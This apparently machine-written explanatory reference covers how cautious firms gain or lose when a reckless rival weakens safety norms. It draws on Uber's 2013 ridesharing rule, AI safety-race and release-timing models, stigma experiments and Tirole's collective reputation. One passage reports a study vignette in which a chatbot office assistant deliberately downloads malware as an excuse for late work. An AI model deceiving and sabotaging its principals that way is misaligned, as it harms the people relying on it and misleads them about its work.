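# How careful firms can gain from a reckless competitor that weakens safety norms

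## How a careful firm can gain from a reckless rival

In April 2013 the car-hire company Uber was losing ground to two smaller rivals, Lyft and Sidecar, which had begun to offer rides with drivers who held no commercial licence. Regulators in most American cities had allowed this. Uber had stayed out of that market, but it now published a rule for entering it. If a competitor ran such a service in a city for 30 days without direct enforcement against its drivers, Uber would treat the regulator's inaction as "tacit approval" and start its own service (Uber, 2013). If the regulator acted against the drivers within the 30 days, Uber would stay out. Uber could therefore learn what each city tolerated while Lyft and Sidecar took the legal risk.

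The same thing can happen in any market where firms' conduct depends partly on what people have come to expect of them. When one firm openly takes risks, the public and regulators either get used to the risks or punish that firm and spare the others. A more cautious competitor may benefit in both cases. Here, the *reckless firm* is the one that openly takes greater safety or legal risks than its rivals, and the *careful firm* is a rival that takes visibly fewer at the time in question. These terms are relative. Uber was the careful firm compared with Lyft and Sidecar in April 2013, whatever its motives or later conduct.

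The *safety norm* is the level of care that the public, regulators and the industry expect, whether or not a law requires it. *Norm erosion* is a fall in that level after violations go unpunished or become familiar. Norms matter most where there is little law, as is often the case with a new technology. Without a mature standard, industry practice becomes the baseline, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as being in this position.

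### Free riding, safety races and drift

Free riding, in the ordinary sense, means using a public good without paying for it. The philosopher Tim Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, gives the example of a city subway. Everyone benefits if everyone pays, but each resident does better by keeping the money and riding anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three conditions that tempt members of a group to free ride. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member loses more by contributing than they gain from it, and one member's choice hardly affects what the rest do. The contribution may be money or restraint, as when factories limit their pollution.

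A careful firm can benefit from a reckless rival much as a free rider would. If the rival's risk-taking makes a regulator more lenient, every firm in the industry can use that leniency, whatever harm it does to everyone else. Lyft and Sidecar took the risk involved in producing it, and Uber proposed to use it. The more obvious free rider is the reckless firm, because safety in an industry is largely a matter of restraint. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* describes this in frontier AI, where customers know the industry's reputation better than they know any one product, and firms that take fewer precautions benefit from their competitors' higher standards.

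Part of the careful firm's gain comes from entering late. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that a firm entering after the front-runner can free-ride on its research, knows more about the market and acts "under more regulatory certainty". A latecomer can get these advantages from a careful pioneer too, whereas the pattern described here depends on the pioneer's carelessness.

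A safety race is easier to confuse with it, because in both cases an outside observer can see a rival lower its safeguards and the careful firm follow. In the race that Askell and colleagues describe, one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, the others see their expected ranking fall, and they cut too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), by Fernández Domingos and Han, reports the same reaction in the laboratory, where players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so.

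Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models the race mathematically. Each player decides how loosely to restrict a risky technology. A looser choice improves that player's odds of winning a prize, but the loosest choice anyone makes determines the probability of a catastrophe that hits them all. A player more cautious than the most reckless one therefore always gains by loosening its restrictions to the rival's level, because this improves its odds of winning without making a catastrophe more likely. In any equilibrium without randomised choices, all players are equally loose, and the preferences of the most reckless player alone determine which levels can last.

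In Polborn's model, though, a player that doesn't change its own precautions only loses when a rival becomes more reckless. Its chance of winning the prize falls and, if that rival is already the most reckless player, the chance of catastrophe rises. The player can limit these losses by taking fewer precautions itself. This suggests we can tell a race from a case where the careful firm gains by asking whether that firm would have preferred its rival to be more careful. It would in a race, but not if it gains from the rival's recklessness.

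A third related idea is what Barkett and colleagues call normalization of deviance. The term comes from a study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had documented erosion of the space shuttle's booster seals for years, and each flight that came back safely made the next approval easier. This kind of drift happens within a single organisation, among people who sincerely believe they are being safe, and it doesn't require a competitor. It may well explain how a firm becomes reckless, but the question here is how that recklessness affects its competitors.

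### What a rival's recklessness does to a careful firm

The first effect is the *erosion gain*, which is what a careful firm saves, or is newly allowed to do, because the expected level of care has fallen. The firm might test for two months instead of six, or launch a product it had held back. Uber's gain would have been a whole line of business.

Expectations can fall because a regulator does nothing, or because people stop minding. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, by Pillai, Fazio and Effron, provides some evidence for the second. They texted news headlines to 607 Americans over 15 days, including repeated, invented reports of corporate wrongdoing. On the sixteenth day, participants rated the repeated wrongdoings 79.4 out of 100 for how unethical they were, and new ones 80.9. Pillai and colleagues think a key reason is that people get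 less angry about a misdeed when they read about it repeatedly, and so judge it more mildly.

An effect of a point and a half is small. The experiment also repeated identical headlines, whereas a norm erodes through a series of different acts, and it did not test whether participants would accept weaker rules. It supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its size in a real industry. Barkett and colleagues suspect that the effect in AI is large, since each generation of systems that companies deploy without catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for. They infer this from disasters in other industries, and they say that their cases show how such drift operates, not how often it ends in failure.

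A careful firm can also win customers, trust or permits because it looks safer than the reckless one, which is called the *contrast gain*. The best experimental evidence for it concerns protest movements. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports experiments in which 2,772 people read about two groups within one movement. The description of the second group stayed the same, but readers found it less radical and supported it more when the first group used tactics such as property destruction. In the experiment on climate activism, average support rose from 69.3 to 73.2. Radical tactics produced this effect, and a radical agenda had much less influence. The design probably overstates the effect, as the paper acknowledges, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. With a longer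 gap, people's dislike of the first group may affect their view of the second.

Something similar happened among AI companies in early 2026. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, refused to let the US Department of War use its models for "all lawful purposes", a phrase that could have covered surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its competitor OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, then signed its own agreement with the department. Users called for a boycott of ChatGPT, and over the following weekend Claude overtook it to reach first place in Apple's App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

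Contrast gain can explain only the last few places of Claude's rise, because Claude had already climbed from 42nd place into the top ten after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements and stayed there. The lead was brief, according to 9to5Mac, and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) described the long-term effect on Anthropic's business as still unclear. The gain also has to be weighed against a lost Pentagon contract, an order to every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology, and an official label as a "supply-chain risk". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disputed the contrast itself, saying that OpenAI's agreement kept the core safeguards Anthropic had demanded, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance. If that is right, the two companies' safeguards differed less than their reputations did, although a difference in reputation is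 enough to produce a contrast gain.

The third effect, *blame spillover*, works against the careful firm. It is the loss of trust, sales or freedom that a firm suffers for a rival's conduct. Early research on car recalls, summarised by the American Marketing Association (2017), measured it using internet chatter about Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler. A 1% rise in concern about one model line cost a rival $3.8 million a month in sales revenue. Spillover was most likely when the troubled brand dominated the market or came from the same country as the rival.

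Misconduct by one AI may be especially likely to damage the reputation of others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had people read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot, that deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the first experiment, the misconduct lowered readers' opinion of human assistants and chatbot assistants in general by about the same amount. In the second, the assistant had a name, and readers were asked about humans or AIs in general. This time the misconduct lowered their opinion of AIs but not of humans. Readers were judging moral character in an invented story, not choosing a product or supplier. Still, the result gives a company reason to doubt that customers would blame only its rival for a chatbot scandal.

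The same scandal can produce both spillover, which hurts the accused firm's rivals, and contrast, which helps them. *When Scandal Hits, It Pays to Resemble the Villain*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, reports Naumovska and Lavie's study of 242 American software firms between 1991 and 2001, a period with 16 enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation. The accused firms lost an average of $447 million in market value, and their unaccused peers lost $78 million each. But firms whose products overlapped almost completely with the accused firm's, five or six out of about 76 rivals, gained value, presumably because its customers needed another supplier. Bocconi University quotes Naumovska and Lavie's advice that such close competitors stress how similar their products are.

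The study is about accounting fraud, and safety failures may affect rivals differently, since buyers who fear a product may not want a close copy of it. Share prices also show only the net result, so a firm whose price didn't move may have felt neither effect, or two strong effects that cancelled out. The study does show that firms in the same industry can be affected differently. The firm best placed to gain sells nearly the same product as the offender and has convinced people that it behaves differently.

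### Why the two gains pull against each other

A careful firm can't count on getting both gains in full. It gains from contrast only while the public still cares about safety, since customers won't switch suppliers over a risk that no longer bothers them, but it benefits from erosion only as the public cares less. If the firm uses the weaker norms to test less or launch sooner, it also starts to resemble its rival, which reduces the contrast.

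A careful firm can still gain both from contrast with a reckless rival and from erosion of the norm. The gains may come at different times, with customers leaving the reckless firm in the first months and expectations falling over the following years. They may come from different audiences, if regulators relax while customers stay nervous. Or the norm may weaken on one point and hold on another, as Uber was counting on in 2013. It hoped to gain from erosion on licences by following its rivals into unlicensed rides, and from contrast on safety by promising insurance of at least $1 million per incident and background checks stricter than any local regulator required.

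### A payoff rule

The balance of the three effects fits into one line. The rule below is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. For each unit of rival recklessness, the careful firm's payoff changes by

E + G − sL

where E is the erosion gain, G the contrast gain, L the total penalty that the recklessness brings down on the industry, and s the share of that penalty that falls on the careful firm. The penalty includes fines, lost sales and new restrictions. Take E = 3, G = 2 and L = 30.

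| Share of the penalty (s) | Gains (E + G) | Blame borne (sL) | Change in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| 1/6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 9 | −4 |

The break-even share is (E + G)/L, here 5/30 or one sixth. Below that share, the careful firm does better the more reckless its rival becomes, but it has a selfish reason to want the rival restrained once its share is higher. A heavier penalty lowers the threshold. If L doubles to 60, a firm with a share of 0.1 goes from gaining 2 to losing 1. Fading public concern also lowers the threshold. If G falls to zero while L stays at 30, the threshold drops to one tenth and the same firm breaks even.

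The rule wrongly treats its terms as independent. A firm that uses more of the slack raises E, but it also shrinks G and probably raises s, since outsiders have less reason to tell it apart from the offender. Economists study that last problem as collective reputation, and have also built formal models of weakening norms and release timing. The timing is also less even than the formula implies. Gains tend to come gradually, while a penalty can arrive all at once after an accident, so a firm may appear to benefit for years before it ends up with a net loss.

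The rule includes harm to people outside the industry only to the extent that someone turns it into a penalty. Suppose each unit of the rival's recklessness does 40 units of harm to the public, and the careful firm's own relaxed precautions add 5 more. With s at 0.1, the careful firm still gains 2, while the public is 45 worse off. Even if the whole penalty of 30 went to the victims, 15 units of harm would remain uncompensated.

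Such a gap between harm and penalty is likely in AI. Companies have less reason to spend on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, which harm the people depicted. Askell and colleagues point to biased software for assessing defendants before trial, which harms the defendants rather than the courts that buy it.

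Weakening a norm doesn't always do harm. Some rules protect incumbents more than they protect the public, and Uber argued that unlicensed ridesharing would bring cheaper and more reliable transport. Whether a norm was worth keeping is a separate question from who profited when it weakened.

### Four questions for every case

A careful firm may prosper after a rival's scandal because it had a better product or better luck. Showing that it gained from the rival's recklessness requires evidence on four questions.

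1. Did expectations fall? The evidence would be a regulator that stopped enforcing, a rule that someone relaxed, or a public that put up with what it used to condemn. Bad headlines alone can just as well mean that the norm is holding.
2. Did the careful firm use the slack? It must have done something it had previously held back from, or dropped a precaution it used to take. Otherwise it has no erosion gain, though it may have a contrast gain.
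3. Who was blamed? This is the s of the payoff rule, and it calls for sales, share prices, permits or surveys from the careful firm as well as the reckless one.
4. Did the careful firm help the erosion along or resist it?

The dispute over the Pentagon contract shows how the answers can differ. Users blamed OpenAI, while the government punished Anthropic. The boycott suggests that the users who joined it had not lowered their expectations, and Anthropic gave up business to keep its limits, so it gained nothing from the erosion of safety norms. Its gain came almost entirely from the contrast with OpenAI, and keeping its limits was expensive.

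The last question matters because firms can make the same profit through very different conduct. A firm may lobby for the looser standard, wait for it, or try to stop it. Uber announced in advance that a regulator's inaction would decide its policy. This put some pressure on regulators to act, but it also meant that a larger company would follow if they didn't. Microsoft, by contrast, called for regulation of facial recognition that would oblige every company, itself included, to invest in safeguards against misuse, as Askell and colleagues recount.

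## Economic models of weakening norms and careless competition

The payoff rule takes the erosion gain as given, so it doesn't explain why expectations fall or why any firm would be reckless. Economists have models for both. One explains how a stigma fades, another when firms rush a release and when they let a rival go first, and a third why a firm that cares about safety may still copy one that doesn't.

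### How news about other people weakens a stigma

People avoid some acts because of what the acts would reveal about them. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) model this in *From Extreme to Mainstream*. People in the model are either xenophobic or tolerant, and nobody knows exactly how common each type is. Everyone sees public news about this, such as an election result, and then chooses between a xenophobic act and a tolerant one. People get some direct satisfaction from the act that matches their type. If others are watching, each observer approves of people who seem to share the observer's type.

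Everyone does what they like in private, but in public xenophobes have to weigh the satisfaction of acting on their views against other people's approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the act itself is worth 1 to them, that the approval of the whole audience would be worth 2, and that the audience reads their choice correctly. If they think 20% of the audience shares their view, acting openly brings 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and passing as tolerant brings 1.6, so they hide their view. If an election result raises their estimate to 40%, acting openly brings 1.8 and hiding brings 1.2, so they act openly. They switch because their estimate of what other people think has changed, even though nobody's opinion of immigrants has.

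The news also affects how observers judge the act. When xenophobes seem rare, only a real xenophobe would perform it in public. Once they seem common, some tolerant people may perform it too, to fit in. The act is then weaker evidence that a person is xenophobic, so even an observer who dislikes xenophobes has less reason to punish it.

Bursztyn and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour with 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh metropolitan area in 2018. Half read that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 election, and half read that Hillary Clinton had won Pittsburgh's county, both of which were true. Participants could then earn $1 by authorising a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which seeks to reduce legal and illegal immigration. Some were assured that their choice would stay anonymous, while the rest had reason to think that it might appear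 with their names on a website for local participants.

A second experiment tested the effect on how people judge others. In November 2018, 1,830 self-identified Democrats each divided $2 between themselves and someone who had authorised the donation in the first experiment. The participants knew which candidate had won in that person's area and whether the donation had been private or public.

| Candidate named as the local winner | Donated in private | Donated in public | Average given to a private donor | Average given to a public donor |
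|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 30% | 20% | $0.78 | $0.81 |
| Trump | 31% | 33% | $0.78 | $0.88 |

The prospect of publicity cut donations by ten percentage points among people who had read about Clinton's win, but made no significant difference among those who had read about Trump's. Private donations were the same in both groups, so news of Trump's win does not seem to have made participants more hostile to immigrants. It did raise their average estimate of the share of local voters with anti-immigrant views, from 42.6% to 50.1%. These estimates are weaker evidence than the donations because participants gave them afterwards, and some may have adjusted them to justify their decision.

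The Pittsburgh comparison can't show whether the Trump news removed a stigma or the Clinton news created one. An earlier online experiment suggests that the Trump news removed a stigma, because it found a gap between private and public donations in the weeks before the 2016 election and none in the week after.

The Democrats in the second experiment were more lenient only towards people who had donated publicly in an area that Trump had won, where social pressure could explain the donation. The seven-cent difference between these donors and public donors in Clinton areas is borderline statistically significant. The difference is clearer in the share of participants who gave nothing, which was 8% for public donors in Trump areas and between 18% and 22% for everyone else.

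### From people to firms

The model carries over to firms roughly as follows.

| In the model | When the violator is a firm |
|---|---|
| A person's type | Whether the firm would cut precautions if nobody minded |
| The stigmatised act | A release with less testing than the safety norm calls for |
| Direct satisfaction | The profit from releasing sooner or more cheaply |
| The audience | Customers, regulators, employees and investors |
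| Approval | Sales, permits, recruits and funding |
| Public news | Evidence of how many firms cut precautions, or how many people accept it |

News that a reckless firm has gone unpunished lets a competitor that privately wanted to release early do so with less damage to its image, which is an erosion gain. The second experiment suggests a further advantage for followers. A firm that cuts its testing after its rivals do can plausibly blame competition, and observers who still disapprove may judge it more mildly for that reason. The firm that went first can't use this excuse, because it faced no such pressure at the time.

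The model also suggests that as stigma weakens, norm erosion should first affect precautions that outsiders can see, such as publishing a safety report before a launch, because stigma restrains only visible behavior.

The comparison with firms fails in several ways. An election aggregates the private opinions of many people, whereas an industry may have five large firms, and a careless launch by one may only reveal something about that firm. The reactions of regulators and customers are probably better evidence of what people accept. A very large firm can also change a norm more directly. Bursztyn and colleagues mention historical research on Genoese merchants, in which powerful individuals weakened norms by refusing to apply the punishments and rewards that sustained them.

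Legal liability is another difference. A firm whose product injures someone owes compensation because of the injury, whatever the act reveals about the firm's character. Its stigma can disappear while its liability stays the same, unless courts judge the firm by common industry practice. The audience also has more at stake. People who read about a stranger's donation are only observers, but a dangerous product may injure the customers who buy it, so they have a reason to object however many firms sell it.

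Finally, the participants dealt with each other only once, with two dollars at stake, while firms face the same regulators, customers and rivals for years. A firm may turn down a profitable shortcut today to protect its record, and a regulator that overlooks one violation can still punish the next.

### Releasing first or letting a rival go first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study the danger of the product itself rather than stigma. Two identical firms each have a new AI product that may be unsafe. Each can release it in the first of two periods, in the second, or never. A safe product earns a firm 1 per period if it has the market to itself. An unsafe product causes an accident in the period it is released. The firm then pays liability and, if the accident happens in the first period, withdraws the product. Society bears any harm the liability doesn't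 cover.

A firm that waits can test its product before release. The test never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it misses some unsafe ones. The firm can also watch its rival. AI companies build on similar methods, so their products' risks are correlated, and an accident at one firm is evidence about the other's product. The drawback of waiting is the rival's first-mover advantage. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market after the other enters. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this, including the data that early users provide and the difficulty of switching suppliers.

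Suppose, for example, that the correlation is perfect, so the products are either both safe or both unsafe, with even odds. Liability for an accident is 1.2, and the two periods count equally. If both firms release at once, they split the market and the liability. Each earns ½ in each period if the products are safe and pays 0.6 if they aren't, an average of 0.2. If both wait for a perfect test, each earns ½ in the second period if the products are safe and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.25. Both firms therefore do better if both wait.

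But suppose a firm releasing alone would keep 90% of the market. It would earn 1 in the first period and 0.9 in the second if its product were safe, and pay 1.2 if it were unsafe, for an average of 0.35. Its rival would get a tenth of the market in the second period, worth 0.05 on average. Each firm then does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so neither uses the perfect safety test available to both, and each ends up with 0.2. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

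The outcome depends on the assumptions about the market. The payoffs in this table come from applying Choi and colleagues' formulas for perfectly correlated products to invented numbers.

| Market | Both release | Release alone | Wait while the rival releases | Both wait | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mover keeps 90%; perfect test | 0.200 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.250 | Both release |
| First mover keeps 65%; perfect test | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.250 | Both release or both wait |
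| First mover keeps 55%; test finds half of all dangers | 0.200 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.025 | One releases, one waits |
| First mover keeps 55%; test finds 70% of dangers; products unsafe with probability 60% | 0.040 | −0.100 | 0.180 | 0.016 | Both wait |

When the first mover gets a 65% share, a firm will wait if it expects its rival to wait. If it expects its rival to release, it will release too, partly because two firms in the market share the cost of an accident. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out, and they find that it greatly widens the range of conditions under which firms release too early.

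When the first mover keeps only 55% of the market and the safety test is poor, one firm waits for the other to release its product. That release shows whether both products are safe, and the firm that waited can still win 45% of the market. It earns 0.225, more than the firm that released first. The other firm releases anyway because it would earn only 0.025 if both relied on the poor test.

The waiting firm in this market has no reason to want a more careful rival, since it earns 0.225 when its rival releases and 0.025 when the rival waits too. In the market with the 90% first mover, the same release would cut a waiting firm's earnings from 0.25 to 0.05. Whether a rival's release helps or hurts a waiting firm depends on how much of the market a latecomer can still win and how much it learns by watching.

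In the riskiest market, each firm would like the other to release first, so neither releases, although both would earn more if they released together. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, judged by the firms' joint profit. The public may well be better off without the releases if an accident would do great harm.

The general results follow the same pattern. As products become more likely to be unsafe, the market tends to move from a race to insufficient entry, and then to a point where no firm would release early even if the firms coordinated. A larger first-mover advantage makes a race more likely. A higher correlation between the products' safety does too, because the early firm's lead over a competitor matters only if both products turn out to be safe, and a higher correlation makes that more likely. Better testing can increase or reduce either racing or insufficient entry.

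When the correlation is low, a firm can also gain from waiting if the rival's product fails, because the rival leaves the market and its customers need another supplier. This resembles a contrast gain, except that customers switch because the rival is gone, whether or not they trust the remaining firm more.

### Evidence of safety versus weaker expectations

The waiting firm in this model gains information, while liability stays at 1.2 and nobody's expectations change. Norm erosion would instead lower what a firm pays for an unsafe product without changing how dangerous the product is.

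In a simple example, a firm is alone in a market for one period, and its product has an even chance of being unsafe. The firm earns 1 if the product is safe and faces a liability of 1.2 if it is not, so its expected profit is ½ − 0.6 = −0.1 and it holds the product back. If a rival's experience with a nearly identical product shows that the firm's product is safe, the firm can release it, earn 1 and put nobody at risk. In a second case, the rival's product is too different for the firm to learn anything from it, but it causes an accident that the public tolerates, and the expected cost of an accident falls from 1.2 to 0.6. The firm's expected profit rises to ½ − 0.3 = 0.2, so it releases the product, which still has an even chance of causing harm.

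A careful firm may follow a reckless one because it is learning from the rival's experience or because the rival has weakened safety norms. These cases look alike to outsiders at first but are easier to tell apart after an accident. If the products are similar, a rival's accident is evidence that the firm's own product is riskier than it thought, so a firm that is learning should become more careful. A firm that relaxes after an accident because nobody was punished for it is benefiting from norm erosion.

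A launch that goes well is harder to interpret. In the model, one period on the market reveals for certain whether a product is safe, but real harms may take longer to appear. Choi and colleagues' formula for updating beliefs after a clean test can be applied to a quiet launch too. If a product is unsafe with probability λ, and testing or use would expose the danger with probability β, then the probability that it is unsafe after no bad news is

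λ(1 − β) / (1 − λβ)

With both at one half, the probability falls from one half to one third. A firm or regulator that relaxes to that extent is learning from the evidence. One that treats the quiet launch as proof of safety ignores the remaining one-in-three risk and weakens the safety norm more than the evidence supports. This fits Barkett and colleagues' account of the space shuttle, in which each safe return made the next approval easier.

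When a rival's product fails, a firm may also have good evidence from testing its own. Suppose each product starts with an even chance of being unsafe, and the products are correlated halfway between independent and identical. A rival's accident then raises the probability that the firm's own product is unsafe to 75%. If the firm's product has passed a test that catches 90% of dangers, the probability falls to 23%. If the test catches only half, it falls to 60%. At a liability of 1.2, releasing the product is profitable only if this probability is below about 45%. So a careful firm whose testing is good enough may carry on after a competitor's accident without ignoring it.

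Firms can also learn what regulators will tolerate instead of how dangerous a practice is. Uber's 30-day rule, for example, gave the company much more information about enforcement than about the safety of unlicensed rides.

### What liability and regulation can do about early releases

Liability can correct part of the problem. For a single firm, Choi and colleagues find that the right level is

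L = D / (1 + C)

where D is the total harm from an accident and C is the benefit to consumers, measured as a multiple of the firm's profit. If the harm is 9 and consumers gain twice what the firm earns, the firm should pay 3. Making it pay the full 9 would leave it too cautious, because it bears all of the harm but receives only a third of the benefit.

With two firms, the same formula aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but they still race because each wants the larger market share. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the first-mover advantage, for example through public support for AI models that anyone can download and adapt. They also want academic researchers to have more computing power and data, which could make AI systems less alike. If governments have little control over these things, Choi and colleagues favour direct regulation based on risk, such as the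 EU's AI Act.

A government could also set liability above the formula's level. In the market where the first mover keeps 90%, any liability above 1.8 would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. But liability this high could keep worthwhile products off other markets.

The model is limited as an account of careful and reckless firms. Its firms are identical, so the careful one is whichever one happens to wait. Choi and colleagues note that real companies differ, and describe Anthropic as known for a strong commitment to safety, but they leave such differences out of the model. Firms in the model can't spend money on making a product safer, and they can always withdraw a dangerous one before it does more damage.

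The most important omission here is blame spillover, the loss of trust in the waiting firm when its rival has an accident. Jean Tirole's model of collective reputation addresses this problem. In the market where one firm waits and the other releases, the waiting firm gains 0.2 on average from its rival's decision, and the rival has an accident half the time. The waiting firm's gain would disappear if it lost 0.4 per accident from lower sales or new restrictions, which is only a third of the rival's own loss of 1.2.

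### A firm that values safety more than its rivals do

Polborn models a safety race in which some players may care more about winning than others. A catastrophe costs every player 1. Otherwise, the winner receives a prize worth π to that player, and the losers receive 0. A player who values safety more has a lower π. A player with π = 0.1 would accept one more percentage point of catastrophe risk in return for ten more percentage points of winning probability.

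Each player i chooses a level of looseness, x. Its payoff is

[1 − F(x_max)] × (x_i^α / Σ x_j^α) × π_i − F(x_max)

Here F is the probability of a catastrophe, which depends only on the loosest choice, x_max. The fraction is the player's chance of winning, and α measures how much a looser, and therefore more powerful, technology raises that chance.

A more cautious player always gains by matching the loosest one, so all players end up equally loose. That shared level lasts if no player wants to be looser still. The player with the highest π is always the most tempted to loosen further, so if that player is content with the shared level, the others are too. The other players' greater concern for safety therefore has no effect on the outcome.

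Polborn gives an example in which the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness. With two players, a maximum π of 0.1 and α = 3, the risk is at least 6.7% in every equilibrium. When α is 30, so that a small technological lead almost decides the contest, the risk is at least 42%. Complete recklessness by all players is always an equilibrium too, because one player can't reduce the risk by being careful while the others stay reckless.

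When α is 3, two firms that each have a π of 0.01 could hold the risk down to 0.7%. If one of them instead faces a rival with a π of 0.1, the risk rises to at least 6.7%. If the careful firm halved its looseness while its rival's stayed the same, its chance of winning would drop from one half to one ninth, and the risk would still be 6.7%. The careful firm is better off matching its rival, and outsiders who see it do so learn little about how much it values safety.

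By Polborn's formula, though, such a firm gains only about 0.004 from matching, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1. It would gain about 0.06, some sixteen times as much, from a rule that held both firms to the level that carries a 0.7% risk. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita making the related point that AI companies calling for regulation need not be acting out of public spirit, because common rules relieve them of some of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

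A binding promise could help as well. Polborn's players choose at the same time, so none of them can influence the others by going first. If the careful firm could instead commit in advance to being half as loose, the same formula implies that the rival would tighten its own restrictions somewhat, because it would already win about three times in four and would gain less from loosening further. The risk would fall from 6.7% to about 4.9%. The careful firm would win only a quarter of the time but still be better off, because it values safety so much more than the prize. UChicago Harris describes a similar result in a later model that Polborn wrote with two colleagues, where a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. In either model, an announcement would not be enough if the firm could quietly drop it.

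The two models differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. In Polborn's 2025 model, competition is most dangerous with two players. Adding a third lowers the minimum risk from 6.7% to 6.1%, because a small increase in looseness is less likely to beat two opponents than one. But Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that risk rises with the number of firms. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts it towards speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not. The prediction depends on whether looseness takes no resources or competes with safety for money and staff, so neither model settles whether an industry with fewer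 firms would be safer.

Polborn's result about matching depends on the assumptions that everyone suffers equally from a catastrophe and that only the least restrained player affects its probability. He also applies the model to criminal gangs, which all face a crackdown if the violence goes too far. For an industry, the equivalent would be a general ban after one firm's accident. In an ordinary product failure, however, the firm that made the product usually pays a large part of the cost, so its own precautions still protect it when a rival takes none.

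Staying stricter can also make sense when risky development requires costly investment. Polborn notes that players who value winning much less than the leader may then hold back. In his model, a more cautious player always has worse odds, so a firm can't benefit from the contrast with a reckless rival. But if enough customers preferred the safer product, caution could improve a firm's chances.

### What changes when firms keep meeting

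In all of these models, firms can act on at most two dates. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Under a pattern of behaviour called the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other pause together, as long as their technology isn't too far ahead of safety research. Beyond that point they both race. If one firm gets ahead, the other races to catch up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond the safe level and waits for either its rival or safety research to reach it.

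Under this pattern, a firm that breaks away gets only a temporary lead, so it has less reason to do so. This restraint depends on each firm being able to see what the other is doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises Fudenberg and Koh's study of two firms that face a common risk of disaster. They find that permanent racing can persist when the risk is low but not when it is high, and that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their capabilities.

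## When blame spreads to rivals: the Volkswagen diesel scandal

A careful firm can look good next to a reckless rival only if outsiders can tell the two apart. When they can't, the careful firm is punished for conduct it had no part in, and its share of the penalty (s in the payoff rule) rises. Volkswagen's diesel scandal provides an unusually clear measurement of this effect. When the company's cheating on emissions came to light in 2015, other German carmakers lost a large part of their American sales as a result, although at the time the American authorities had accused only Volkswagen.

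### How members of a group come to share a reputation

A collective reputation matters only when outsiders can see some but not all of each member's record. Outsiders who saw all of it would judge each member separately, and if they saw none of it, no member would have a reason to protect the group's name. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, models the cases in between.

Tirole writes mainly about corrupt officials and workers inside a firm. To apply the model to an industry, we can treat firms as the members of the group and customers as the outsiders. In each period, every firm meets a new customer, who either trusts it with important work or gives it a smaller job in which cheating would do less damage. The firm then behaves honestly or cheats. Some firms are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists that do whatever pays better in the long run.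 Customers can't tell which type a firm is. If a firm has cheated before, a customer finds out with probability x. Otherwise its record looks clean.

Cheating brings a firm an extra G in each period. Important work is worth B to it and the smaller job is worth b. The number δ, which is below 1, measures how much the next period counts relative to this one. As long as customers trust every firm whose record looks clean, an opportunist stays honest if

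G < xδ(B − b)

The gain from cheating has to be smaller than the value of the work the firm can expect to lose once it has a record to hide.

In this invented example, 30% of firms are honest, 10% always cheat and 60% are opportunists. The value of x is 0.5, δ is 0.8, G is 3 and B − b is 10. Each period, a tenth of the firms leave and new firms in the same mix replace them. Compared with giving a firm the smaller job, a customer gains 1 by trusting an honest firm and loses 3 by trusting a cheat, so customers trust a firm only if it is more than 75% likely to be honest.

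With the same types of firms, this industry can settle into either of two states. In the good state, opportunists are honest because cheating forever would gain them 15 in total but cost them 20 in lost work. Customers trust a firm with a clean-looking record because it is 94% likely to behave honestly. In the bad state, all opportunists cheat, so a firm with a clean-looking record is only 44% likely to behave honestly and customers trust no one. Opportunists then lose nothing by cheating, since honesty wouldn't earn them trust.

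Both states are possible here only when x is between about 0.38 and 0.95. Below that range, cheats go uncaught so often that opportunists never stay honest. Above it, a clean record is such good evidence of honesty that customers trust it even in an industry full of cheats.

### Why one bad period can last

Tirole then considers a single shock to an industry in the good state. For one period, cheating becomes so profitable that every opportunist does it. Conditions then return to normal, but customers may still discover the past cheating, however these firms behave next. The firms therefore have less to lose by cheating again, so they keep cheating.

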